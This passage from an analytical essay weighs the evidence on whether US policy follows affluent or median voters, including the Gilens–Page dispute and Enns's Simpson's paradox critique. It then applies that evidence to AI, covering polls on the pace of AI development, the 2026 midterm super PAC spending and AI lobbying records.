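*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, takes a simpler approach. It counts the questions on which a majority of middle-income people and a majority of the affluent disagreed, and finds only 185 out of 1,779. The affluent got the outcome they wanted on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. With 185 cases, the margin of error on the 53% is about seven points either way, so the result is consistent with the two groups being equally likely to win. Because the two majorities agreed on the other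 questions, the middle-income majority would have got its way on about 90% of all the questions even if the government had always sided with the affluent majority.

Gilens and Page replied in the *Washington Post* in 2016 that counting opposed majorities discards most of the evidence. This is a fair point, because a policy favoured by 51% of one group and 49% of the other counts as a disagreement although the groups hardly differ, while one favoured by 90% and 55% counts as agreement although support is far wider in one group. On the 185 questions, the two groups were only about 11 points apart on average. But the reply doesn't support the strong claim that policy ignores the middle and follows the affluent. If that were true, the affluent should have won more than 53% of the direct contests, even close ones.

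### How a gap between rich and poor misled the analysis

In all this work, it is very hard to tell whose preferences policy follows, because rich and poor people mostly favour the same policies. Across the 1,779 questions, support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. (The podcast Strength In Numbers wrongly summarises this as the groups agreeing 94% of the time. If one group's support were always 20 points higher than the other's, the correlation would be 1.)

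In his 2012 book, Gilens tried to solve this by keeping only the questions where support differed by more than 10 percentage points, which left 723 questions for the 10th and 90th percentiles. He then estimated responsiveness to each group separately and got coefficients of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. The coefficients use log-odds, so a rise in support among the affluent from 50% to 73% multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.6, which would raise a one-in-three chance to 44%. The same rise among the poor would have almost no effect.

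Enns showed that keeping only these questions can create Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. In the invented example below, each row stands for 100 proposals.

| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
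| Affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Among proposals the affluent like more, 20 extra points of support from the poor go with 10 extra points of adoption, and the same is true among proposals the poor like more. But if we combine all four rows, the link disappears. The government adopts 40% of proposals whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them (the figure for 50% support is the average of 50% and 30% adoption). As support from the affluent rises, the combined adoption rate rises from 30% to 40% to 50%. An analyst who looked only at the combined figures would conclude that policy ignores the poor.

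Yet I built the table from a rule that weighs both groups equally.

A proposal's chance of adoption is a quarter of its support among the poor plus a quarter of its support among the affluent, plus 20 percentage points if the affluent support it more than the poor do, or 10 points if the poor support it more.

Gilens's data have the same features. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did passed more often at any given level of support, and there were more of them. The 10-point cut-off also makes the two types differ in their support among the poor. If 95% of the poor support a proposal, support among the affluent can't be more than 10 points higher, so the proposals that the affluent liked more had lower support among the poor.

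Enns tested this explanation in three ways. First, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real one, in which both groups had the same influence, and analysed them as Gilens had. Second, he added a term to the model, which he calls a group intercept, for whether the affluent liked a proposal more. Third, he discarded questions until the two types of proposal had matching levels of support.

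| Analysis of questions with a gap above 10 points | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's original | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Artificial data with equal influence | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data with a group intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Real data after matching | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The second row is the most damaging to Gilens's argument, because he would have found almost exactly the same numbers if rich and poor had equal influence.

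The evidence is weaker for middle-income people, who matter more for majority rule. The 50th and 90th income percentiles differ by more than 10 points on only 322 questions. On those, Enns estimates a coefficient of 0.66 for the middle after matching, but 0.25 with a group intercept, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The same method gives strange results for other groups. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or moved against them, although women are more than half the population and vote more than men. Enns found that the method also implies no responsiveness to Democrats or independents. In most of his checks on these groups, the estimates became positive and significant once he corrected for the paradox.

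### Why the corrected numbers don't show equal influence

Enns warns against reading 0.33 and 0.31 as proof that rich and poor count equally, and the invented table shows why. Its numbers also fit a rule that ignores the poor, in which the chance of adoption is 15 points plus half the affluent's support, and a third rule that ignores the affluent as well. Further analysis of those four rows could not show which rule the government was using.

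Enns found that the real data have nearly the same problem. He generated artificial policies under three different assumptions about who has influence and applied the group-intercept correction to each.

| Who influenced the artificial policies | Estimate for 10th percentile | Estimate for 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Only the 90th percentile | 0.31 | 0.33 |
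| Only the 10th percentile | 0.33 | 0.29 |

All three are close to the 0.33 and 0.31 in the real data. The correction removes the evidence that policy ignores the poor, but it can't show whether the government listens to everyone or only to the affluent.

Gilens and Page's 2014 article used a different method, so Simpson's paradox doesn't refute it directly. They kept all 1,779 questions and put the groups into one model. Without adjustment, the coefficients are −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. Gilens and Page called these values implausible and attributed them to errors that affect every income group's answers at once. A loaded question, for instance, may raise support among rich and poor together and make their views look more alike than they are. Gilens estimated this shared error by comparing 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked in the same year,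 and subtracted it. The adjustment lowers the correlation between the preferences of average citizens and the affluent from 0.94 in the raw data to 0.78 in the 2014 article.

The result depends on how the model corrects for error. Similar questions can also get different answers because of random sampling or because people have changed their minds, so Enns argues that Gilens must have overestimated the shared error. He reran a version of the model with 3,744 smaller combinations of error. In 12% of them, policy responded positively to the low- or middle-income group. In 56%, the model produced either that result or a significant negative coefficient of the kind Gilens considers implausible. When Enns corrected for random error instead of shared error, the middle-income coefficient rose to 0.98 and the affluent one fell to −0.18, the reverse of the original finding. With both corrections,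 they became −10.02 and 11.14, values that make no sense.

The coefficient for interest groups changed little. It was 0.55 under the first two corrections and 0.45 under the third, and was statistically significant every time. Interest groups' positions differ from the public's often enough for a model to separate the two.

### The public as a whole against organised groups

Since the data can't separate income groups, Enns combined them and compared the whole public with organised groups. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. The difference between the public and business groups isn't statistically significant. These coefficients come from a different kind of model from the one in the 2014 article, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

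Enns takes this as strong evidence that policy reflects what the public wants. It does show that the government is more likely to adopt a popular proposal than an unpopular one, even when business groups hold the same position on both. But the public's preferences correlate at 0.95 with those of people at the 90th income percentile, so the public as a whole would appear to have a large effect even if officials listened only to the affluent. Enns warns against comparing income groups for the same reason. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much the median voter would matter on an issue where the affluent disagreed.

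The estimate for business groups doesn't have this problem, because their positions are almost unrelated to public opinion (a correlation of −0.07). But groups may join fights that they expect to win, or officials may share business's views for their own reasons, and either would make business look more influential than it is. The finding also fits poorly with the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, in which the richer side won only about half the time. However, the two studies measure different things, since Gilens counted groups, not dollars, and his issues were prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

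### Does the correction change the political conclusion?

The statistician Andrew Gelman put this question to Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026). He accepted the methodological point but doubted that much else had changed. Enns's analysis finds that a proposal is more likely to become law if the affluent like it more than the poor do, and Gelman thought this sounded close to what people had always concluded from Gilens's work.

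At the same level of affluent support, a proposal that the affluent liked more than the poor did had about twice the odds of adoption as one that the poor liked more. Enns replied that this pattern is not responsiveness to the affluent and may not even be an advantage for them. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare spending by $700 million. A higher chance of passing such a cut doesn't obviously help the affluent, since most of them opposed it. He also thought it absurd to suppose that politicians compare support between income groups before they vote.

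Enns is right that politicians probably don't do this, but something must explain the difference. Policy may follow people or firms whose views are further from the poor's than the affluent's are, such as billionaires and large companies, a possibility Enns himself mentions. Party control may also explain it. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency in five of the years the data cover, and two of the three in another twelve. A Republican government might pass more of the proposals that better-off people prefer even if no donor asked it to.

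Gelman also suggested that rich people have more influence than others, even if others have some, and that most readers had understood "politicians listen to rich people" in that relative sense. Enns answered that many had taken the claim of no influence literally, and that people who believe it have less reason to vote or campaign. The two positions are compatible. The finding that ordinary people have no influence has lost its main support, but this doesn't undermine the belief that very rich people have extra influence, because that belief never rested on these data, which contain almost nothing about them.

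Neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply to Enns's article. Gilens knew of the argument before publication, since Enns thanks him for comments in the acknowledgements. As of 6 November 2026, the journal's page for the article had two reactions, one from Enns himself and one from Terry Bouricius, who writes on political theory. Bouricius argued that members of Congress may vote like the affluent simply because nearly all of them are affluent.

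### Evidence from other countries

If campaign money were the main reason for unequal influence, influence should be more equal where parties rely less on private donors. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer tested this in Germany, where the state pays much of the parties' costs. They compared answers to about 250 survey questions from 1998 to 2013 with later policy decisions. Policy was linked to the views of the rich but had no link, or a negative one, to the views of the poor. Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro also found that policy in Spain was more responsive to affluent citizens.

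Enns's criticism applies to many of these studies. Some researchers abroad followed Gilens in keeping only the questions on which groups differed, which risks the same paradox. A negative link between policy and the views of the poor is especially suspect, because the method gave that kind of result for American women.

Others, including Lupu and Tirado Castro, put the gap between rich and poor into the model as a variable. Enns objects that this assumes part of the answer. The model is

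chance of adoption = α + β × (support among the rich − support among the poor)

and multiplying out the bracket gives +β for the rich and −β for the poor. Whatever the data contain, the model must find that the two groups have equal and opposite effects. On the American data β is 2.70, so the effect of the poor is −2.70. Suppose 60% of the rich support a proposal and support among the poor rises from 40% to 60%. The gap closes, and the model predicts that the proposal is now less likely to pass, even though a majority of both groups wants it.

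A positive β still means that governments more often adopt the proposals that richer people like relatively more, which is the same pattern as the group intercept in the American data. Because the pattern appears in several countries, American campaign finance is a less likely explanation for it. But a positive β doesn't show that governments ignore the poor, and Enns cites other studies in which policy was closer to the preferences of the middle or even the bottom.

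### From the affluent to AI companies

Someone at the 90th income percentile is a poor stand-in for the people with most at stake in fast AI development. A household needed about $155,000 to reach that level in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Such a couple may own some technology shares through a pension, but they don't have a founder's wealth or employ a lobbyist.

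Gilens and Page argued that the affluent can serve as a proxy for the very wealthy. In a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. That comparison used 13 questions and 76 people in the top 2%. Enns points instead to a survey of very wealthy people around Chicago, whose views on 66 questions correlated at 0.67 with the public's. He argues that, given that correlation, if middle-income and affluent views correlate at 0.94, it is mathematically impossible for the affluent to resemble the very wealthy more than they resemble middle-income people.

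The argument depends on using the raw correlation of 0.94, which limits the correlation between the affluent and the very wealthy to about 0.88. Gilens and Page's adjusted figure of 0.78 raises that maximum to about 0.99, so the affluent could still be a good proxy for the very wealthy. Enns therefore hasn't proved that the proxy fails, but Gilens and Page's evidence that it works is weak.

For AI, the finding on business groups is more useful, because firms are the organised interest in question and because the finding survived every correction. It may not transfer neatly, since the data end before 2010, when super PACs began, and cover issues on which business was usually united. AI companies and their executives have funded both sides. Under Gilens's scoring, a proposal that five groups strongly favour and none oppose gets a score of 1.79. If three other groups strongly oppose it, the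 score falls to 0.41, so even a minority of dissenting firms could cancel most of the industry's advantage on a prominent bill.

That applies less to the details of legislation. Gilens's data include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, and Gilens and Page note that the data contain few narrow measures aimed at one or two firms. Pollsters would almost never ask about a clause that decides which developers an AI law covers, and a single company may face no organised opponent on such a clause.

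## What the majority wants and how much it matters to voters

Pollsters seldom ask about specific provisions of AI laws, but they often ask about the pace of AI, and most of the answers favour caution. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of sampling error is 2.9 points either way, so most American adults almost certainly think AI is moving too fast.

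Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". If about 700 of the respondents were Republicans, their margin of error would be about five points, so the poll can't establish that most Republicans agree.

The same people want things that may conflict with a slower pace. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most also said this of growing the economy, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals. If 80% rated human control highly and more than 50% rated growth highly, at least 30% rated both highly. The poll doesn't show what those people would want if slowing AI reduced economic growth.

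### What "too fast" commits a respondent to

Someone who says "too fast" hasn't said what is moving too fast or how much slower AI should go. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was worried about AI's effects on children. A cap on training the most powerful models might do little for either, because firms could keep putting existing models into trucks and classrooms. Labour rules and limits on chatbots for children might help them both without slowing any laboratory. The 64% therefore doesn't measure support for any particular law.

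Polls that ask what to do about AI get more qualified answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken a week before the AP-NORC poll. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. More people thought the government should restrict AI development than promote it. Yet most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

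A voter can want AI development to slow down and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. Suppose that on the scale from 0 to 10, American development runs at 7 and Chinese development at 5. Slowing American development to 6 would satisfy both wishes. If China is also running at 7, the voter has to give up one wish or hope for an agreement that slows both countries. The policy these voters want therefore depends on how fast China is developing AI, which few of them can know.

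In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The gap between this 80% and AP-NORC's 64% may not reflect a change in opinion, because AP-NORC offered a middle answer and Fox News did not. AP-NORC's total would also have been 80% if 16 points of the 27% who chose "about right" had picked caution when forced to choose. The Fox News question also didn't mention the current pace, so someone who thinks firms are already careful enough could choose careful development without wanting anything to change.

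The Fox News survey found much less agreement about who should regulate AI. Asked to choose, 28% named the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. About 61% chose some part of government, but no single part got more than 26%. A federal law that overrides state rules and a law that protects them could each disappoint most of the people who want caution.

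Wording can change poll answers a lot when people have not thought much about a subject. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. Of the first group, 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second would forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing. George Bishop and colleagues later asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Some of the people who give a view on AI's pace probably haven't thought much about it either. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people in January whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, and 29% weren't sure.

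Even so, several pollsters, using different wordings and samples, found that far more people want caution than speed. This is good evidence that the median voter would like AI to develop more slowly, but weak evidence that voters would support a training cap or a licensing agency. None of these pollsters described such a measure together with its downsides, such as slower growth or medical advances that arrive two years later.

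### How much AI weighs in the vote

The direction of someone's opinion, its salience when they vote and the intensity of their stake can be completely unrelated. A cancer patient whose treatment depends on faster research may have an enormous stake in the pace of AI and never think about it when voting. A homeowner may choose a governor because of the hum from a data centre, although they have much less at stake than the patient. Opinion polls measure direction fairly well, salience with difficulty and intensity hardly at all.

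Estimates of how much AI matters to voters in 2026 range from 1% to 56%, mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in battleground House districts to pick the single most important issue for Congress (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers a survey on which tasks should be among the next Congress's highest priorities. The 56% figure comes from NBC's exit poll, which the Daily Caller News Foundation cites in *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

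| Month in 2026 | People asked | What they had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Likely voters in battleground districts | Choose one top issue | 1% chose AI |
| October | Registered voters | Rate each possible task for Congress | About 40% gave new AI laws high priority |
| October | Registered voters | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 44% said "very important" |
| November | People who had voted | Rate AI and data centres as a factor | 56% said "crucial" or "a major factor" |

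All four results could be true of the same people in the same week. If every voter gave the cost of living a weight of 5, AI a 3 and every other issue a 1, nobody would choose AI as the top issue, but everybody might call it a major factor. A rating also means little without the ratings of other issues. In Pew's survey, AI ranked 11th of 16, far behind the economy, which 84% called very important.

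Exit polls differ from issue lists in other ways too. NBC's question asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter who cared only about electricity bills could answer yes. NBC's respondents had also just seen many campaign advertisements on the subject, and people who have already voted may name a reason because it sounds good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the network's exit poll, where data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue.

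Voters can also call AI a major factor without changing their vote because of it. In Pew's October survey, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Many of those Democratic backers would have voted for their party anyway. If one in 50 of the 56% in NBC's poll had switched from Republican to Democrat over AI, about 1.1% of all votes would have moved, changing the margin between the parties by a little over two points. That would change the outcome only in a close race.

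AI did become more important to voters over 2025 and 2026. In Navigator's national polls, which let people name several priorities, the share who named AI rose from 7% to 21% over that period. Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. Its importance was still low in the summer of 2026. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) lists the subjects voters most wanted candidates to talk about. Economic issues came first at 29%, and AI isn't listed, though the list includes subjects named by as few as 4% of voters.

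AI can have low salience even among voters who care about it, because a voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI can't use the issue to choose between them. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 subjects covered. AP-NORC found in September that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. If the parties moved apart on AI and voters noticed, the issue could decide more votes without any change in what people want.

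Politicians respond to how much they think voters care about an issue, which may lag behind how much voters actually care. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI and data centres. If the staff had been right, members of Congress would have had little to fear from ignoring the majority on AI.

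### What the midterm results can and cannot show

The November 2026 elections look like a natural test, because two groups of super PACs with opposed views on AI spent heavily on them. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and fewer state rules. According to Bloomberg's count, republished by NDTV Profit, it spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won with two races still uncalled. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

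These win rates, 85% and 59%, are almost no evidence of whether the money worked or what voters thought of AI. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose that without the group's money, 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had a 40% chance. About 41 would then be expected to win even if the money had no effect. Similarly, if Public First had picked 17 candidates with a 60% chance each, about 10 would be expected to win without its help. To learn how much the spending mattered, we need to know how each candidate would have done without it.

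Voters in these races often weren't choosing between positions on AI either. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that ads from AI-linked groups usually didn't mention AI. They told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and Republicans that a candidate had Trump's endorsement. Winning because of such ads doesn't give a candidate a mandate on AI.

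A Democratic primary in Manhattan in June came closest to a direct contest. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%, with 85% of the vote counted, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Lasher won with about $18 million spent on his side, against between $15 million and $17 million on Bores's, depending on whether the counts overlap. Lasher's total includes $10 million that HR NEWS reports was spent by a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Without that money, Bores's side would seem to have had nearly twice as much as Lasher's. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports nearly $2 million for Bores from a group that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen set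 up. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, drew a different lesson. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of victory. If those early polls were right, Bores did gain support, but during the same months his allies spent millions, he became better known, and newspapers covered the fight. No one can tell from this race how much of the gain came from voters' dislike of the AI industry.

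The most cited defeat for the industry's side was in South Carolina. Leading the Future and a linked super PAC put between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, into Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign. She won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Graham had said "We need to build data centers" in an August debate, and Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) describes an attack advertisement that tied her campaign to data-centre money.

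But Republicans were losing almost everywhere, including places where the AI issue should have helped them. Trump carried Texas by about 14 points in 2024. Governor Abbott paused data centres there three months before the election and still lost, as did most of the other Republicans on the statewide ballot, although Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting the party's candidates in Texas. CBS News (2026) described its national exit poll as showing a referendum on Trump, driven by prices and also by tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran. Graham had the added disadvantage of having held her late brother's seat only since July, with little record of her own. The swing of 18 points or more in South Carolina is larger than the minimum of about 14 points implied by Abbott's loss, but the difference could have many causes.

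The same swing explains many of the other results. According to TechCrunch's review of the races, summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future's Republican arm also lost with Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, while its Democratic arm won with Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Public First, which takes the opposing side on AI, lost with several Republicans and did better with Democrats. Party predicts these results better than AI policy does. Republicans even lost some seats considered safe, including the one Flint ran for, which Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described in April as reliably Republican.

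A better test would compare Republicans who took the industry's side with Republicans who didn't, in districts where Trump's 2024 margin was about the same. Votes on the issue itself are an even better test because they don't involve parties or candidates. The local votes on data centres went almost entirely one way, but they were held in places where people already cared enough to put a measure on the ballot, and they were about buildings rather than the training of models.

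### Why the AI groups left the contested races

How the groups spent their money may be better evidence than who won. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. According to HR NEWS, by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. These sums are far below the totals the groups reported to Bloomberg, presumably because those totals include issue advertising and late spending.

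Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's unspent reserves fit that account. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the largest spending was still to come, but in late October the network still had $34 million. Donors were uneasy as well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second $25 million gift after many of the company's employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again.

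But a lobby that didn't fear voters might also concentrate on primaries. In a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in it and party labels don't help them choose, so the same advertising money can move more votes. Leading the Future gave roughly this explanation, saying that primary spending did more to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely left the general elections. Public First left even though it was on the popular side of the issue, so unpopularity can't be the whole reason.

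Sledge's 5% also excludes advertising that names no candidate. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) found that a non-profit linked to Leading the Future ordered about $5 million of television advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in September and October, praising the jobs that data centres bring. The network had moved some of its effort from electing allies to changing public opinion, which makes sense if it had come to see public opinion as the obstacle.

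Some politicians backed by Leading the Future still moved toward the voters. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails. We would expect this if AI was becoming more important to voters, because politicians keep the benefit of past support but need votes again in the next election. These positions don't show how either man will act on technical provisions that voters aren't following.

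### Who paid for the campaign for stricter rules

Leading the Future closely fits the simple story about concentrated benefits. Four people and one firm gave about 99% of the $125.8 million the super PAC had received by late October. Truthdig lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their investment firm, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna.

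Public First seems to be an exception to this pattern, because it campaigned for the rules most people say they want and outspent its rival. But its money also came from the AI industry and rich individuals. Anthropic made a large gift to Public First's non-profit arm, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its own gifts must not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems to, because Public First could use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

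The 2026 midterms mostly confirm Olson's theory. There is no sign that millions of ordinary people paid for a lobby. A few large donors paid instead, as patrons did for most of the citizen groups that Walker studied. But the popular version of the argument also depends on the inference that if the public cannot organise, nobody will spend money on its side. The midterms contradict that inference, because the two sides had budgets of similar size.

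It is hard to tell why an AI company pays for stricter rules. If $40 million raised the chance of a favourable federal law by one percentage point, the gift would pay for itself if the law were worth $4 billion to the company, about a quarter of 1% of the $1.5 trillion assumed earlier for Anthropic's value. A law that burdened its rivals more, or reassured its customers, could easily be worth that. Molly White, a researcher who follows the industry, told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But a company whose founders sincerely feared a catastrophe would give to the same group, so the gift, like Altman's request for a licensing agency, fits either motive.

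Whatever their motives, donors decide which policies their money promotes. Public First supports transparency requirements for leading developers, export controls on advanced chips, and the right of states to make their own rules. It did not campaign for a cap on training or a halt to data centres, and Bloomberg describes both Public First and the rival network as unabashed promoters of AI. If one network wanted a pace of 9 on the scale from 0 to 10, the other wanted 7 and the median voter wanted 4, the two networks could spend equal sums, cancel each other out and leave policy at 8. Voters who want a much slower pace had allies in the towns that fought data centres and in smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million each against Flint and against a California congressman, Jimmy Gomez. Both men lost, though the national swing makes it hard to credit the group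 with Flint's defeat. No donor on the scale of Andreessen or Anthropic funded a campaign for a much slower pace.

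## Lobbying and law-making on AI, 2024 to 2026

As well as trying to influence elections, AI companies lobby Congress and federal agencies all year. US law requires them to file quarterly reports of how much they spent and which subjects they raised.

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These sums are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. At that rate Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year, or six-millionths of the $1.5 trillion assumed earlier for its value. Either an extra lobbying dollar buys little, or money isn't what limits a company's influence in Washington.

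The three filings add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two companies use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't show which total is right. POGO also found that the three spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

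Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026). Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, put the 2025 total for 11 large technology companies at more than $105 million. These totals include lobbying on tax, privacy, competition and everything else the companies care about, so nobody can say how much of the money concerned AI.

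### What the lobbying counts measure

Analysts try to isolate AI lobbying by searching the filings for the term. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. But a 36% rise implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the last quarter of that year, so the two analyses can't have counted the same things.

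Counts of clients disagree too. The number that lobbied on AI tripled in 2023, according to an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets that Truthout describes. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that it nearly doubled, from 304 to 594. The report's search also covered data centres and self-driving vehicles, which may have raised its starting number. All the counts show steep growth, but none measures it well.

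Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Because many lobbyists had several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and trade associations accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities, campaign groups and other non-corporate clients for 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91.

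This is roughly what Olson would have predicted about who organises, but it is weaker evidence about who wants faster AI development. Software and services companies made up fewer than a quarter of the pairings, and many of the other clients were in health care, finance, media or manufacturing. A bank may want clear rules about using AI to assess loans, while a publisher may want developers to pay for the text they train on. Defence is another growing part of the total. Dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026).

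The filings are also incomplete and hard to search. A search for "data center" misses a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure". Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client needn't register, and federal filings don't cover lobbying in state capitals or political giving. Before the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 12 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported for lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, though some of it came from donors who want stricter rules.

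Personal access to officials costs almost nothing and may be the most important form of lobbying. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration let the company sell its H200 chips to China in December 2025.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a provision, or whether it got what it wanted. Tanglis and O'Grady's counts of lobbyists can't establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Companies hire lobbyists when they expect laws, so lobbying would have risen with public interest in regulation even if lobbying had no effect. The record of actual decisions is better evidence of whether it did.

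### California's veto and the fight over state laws

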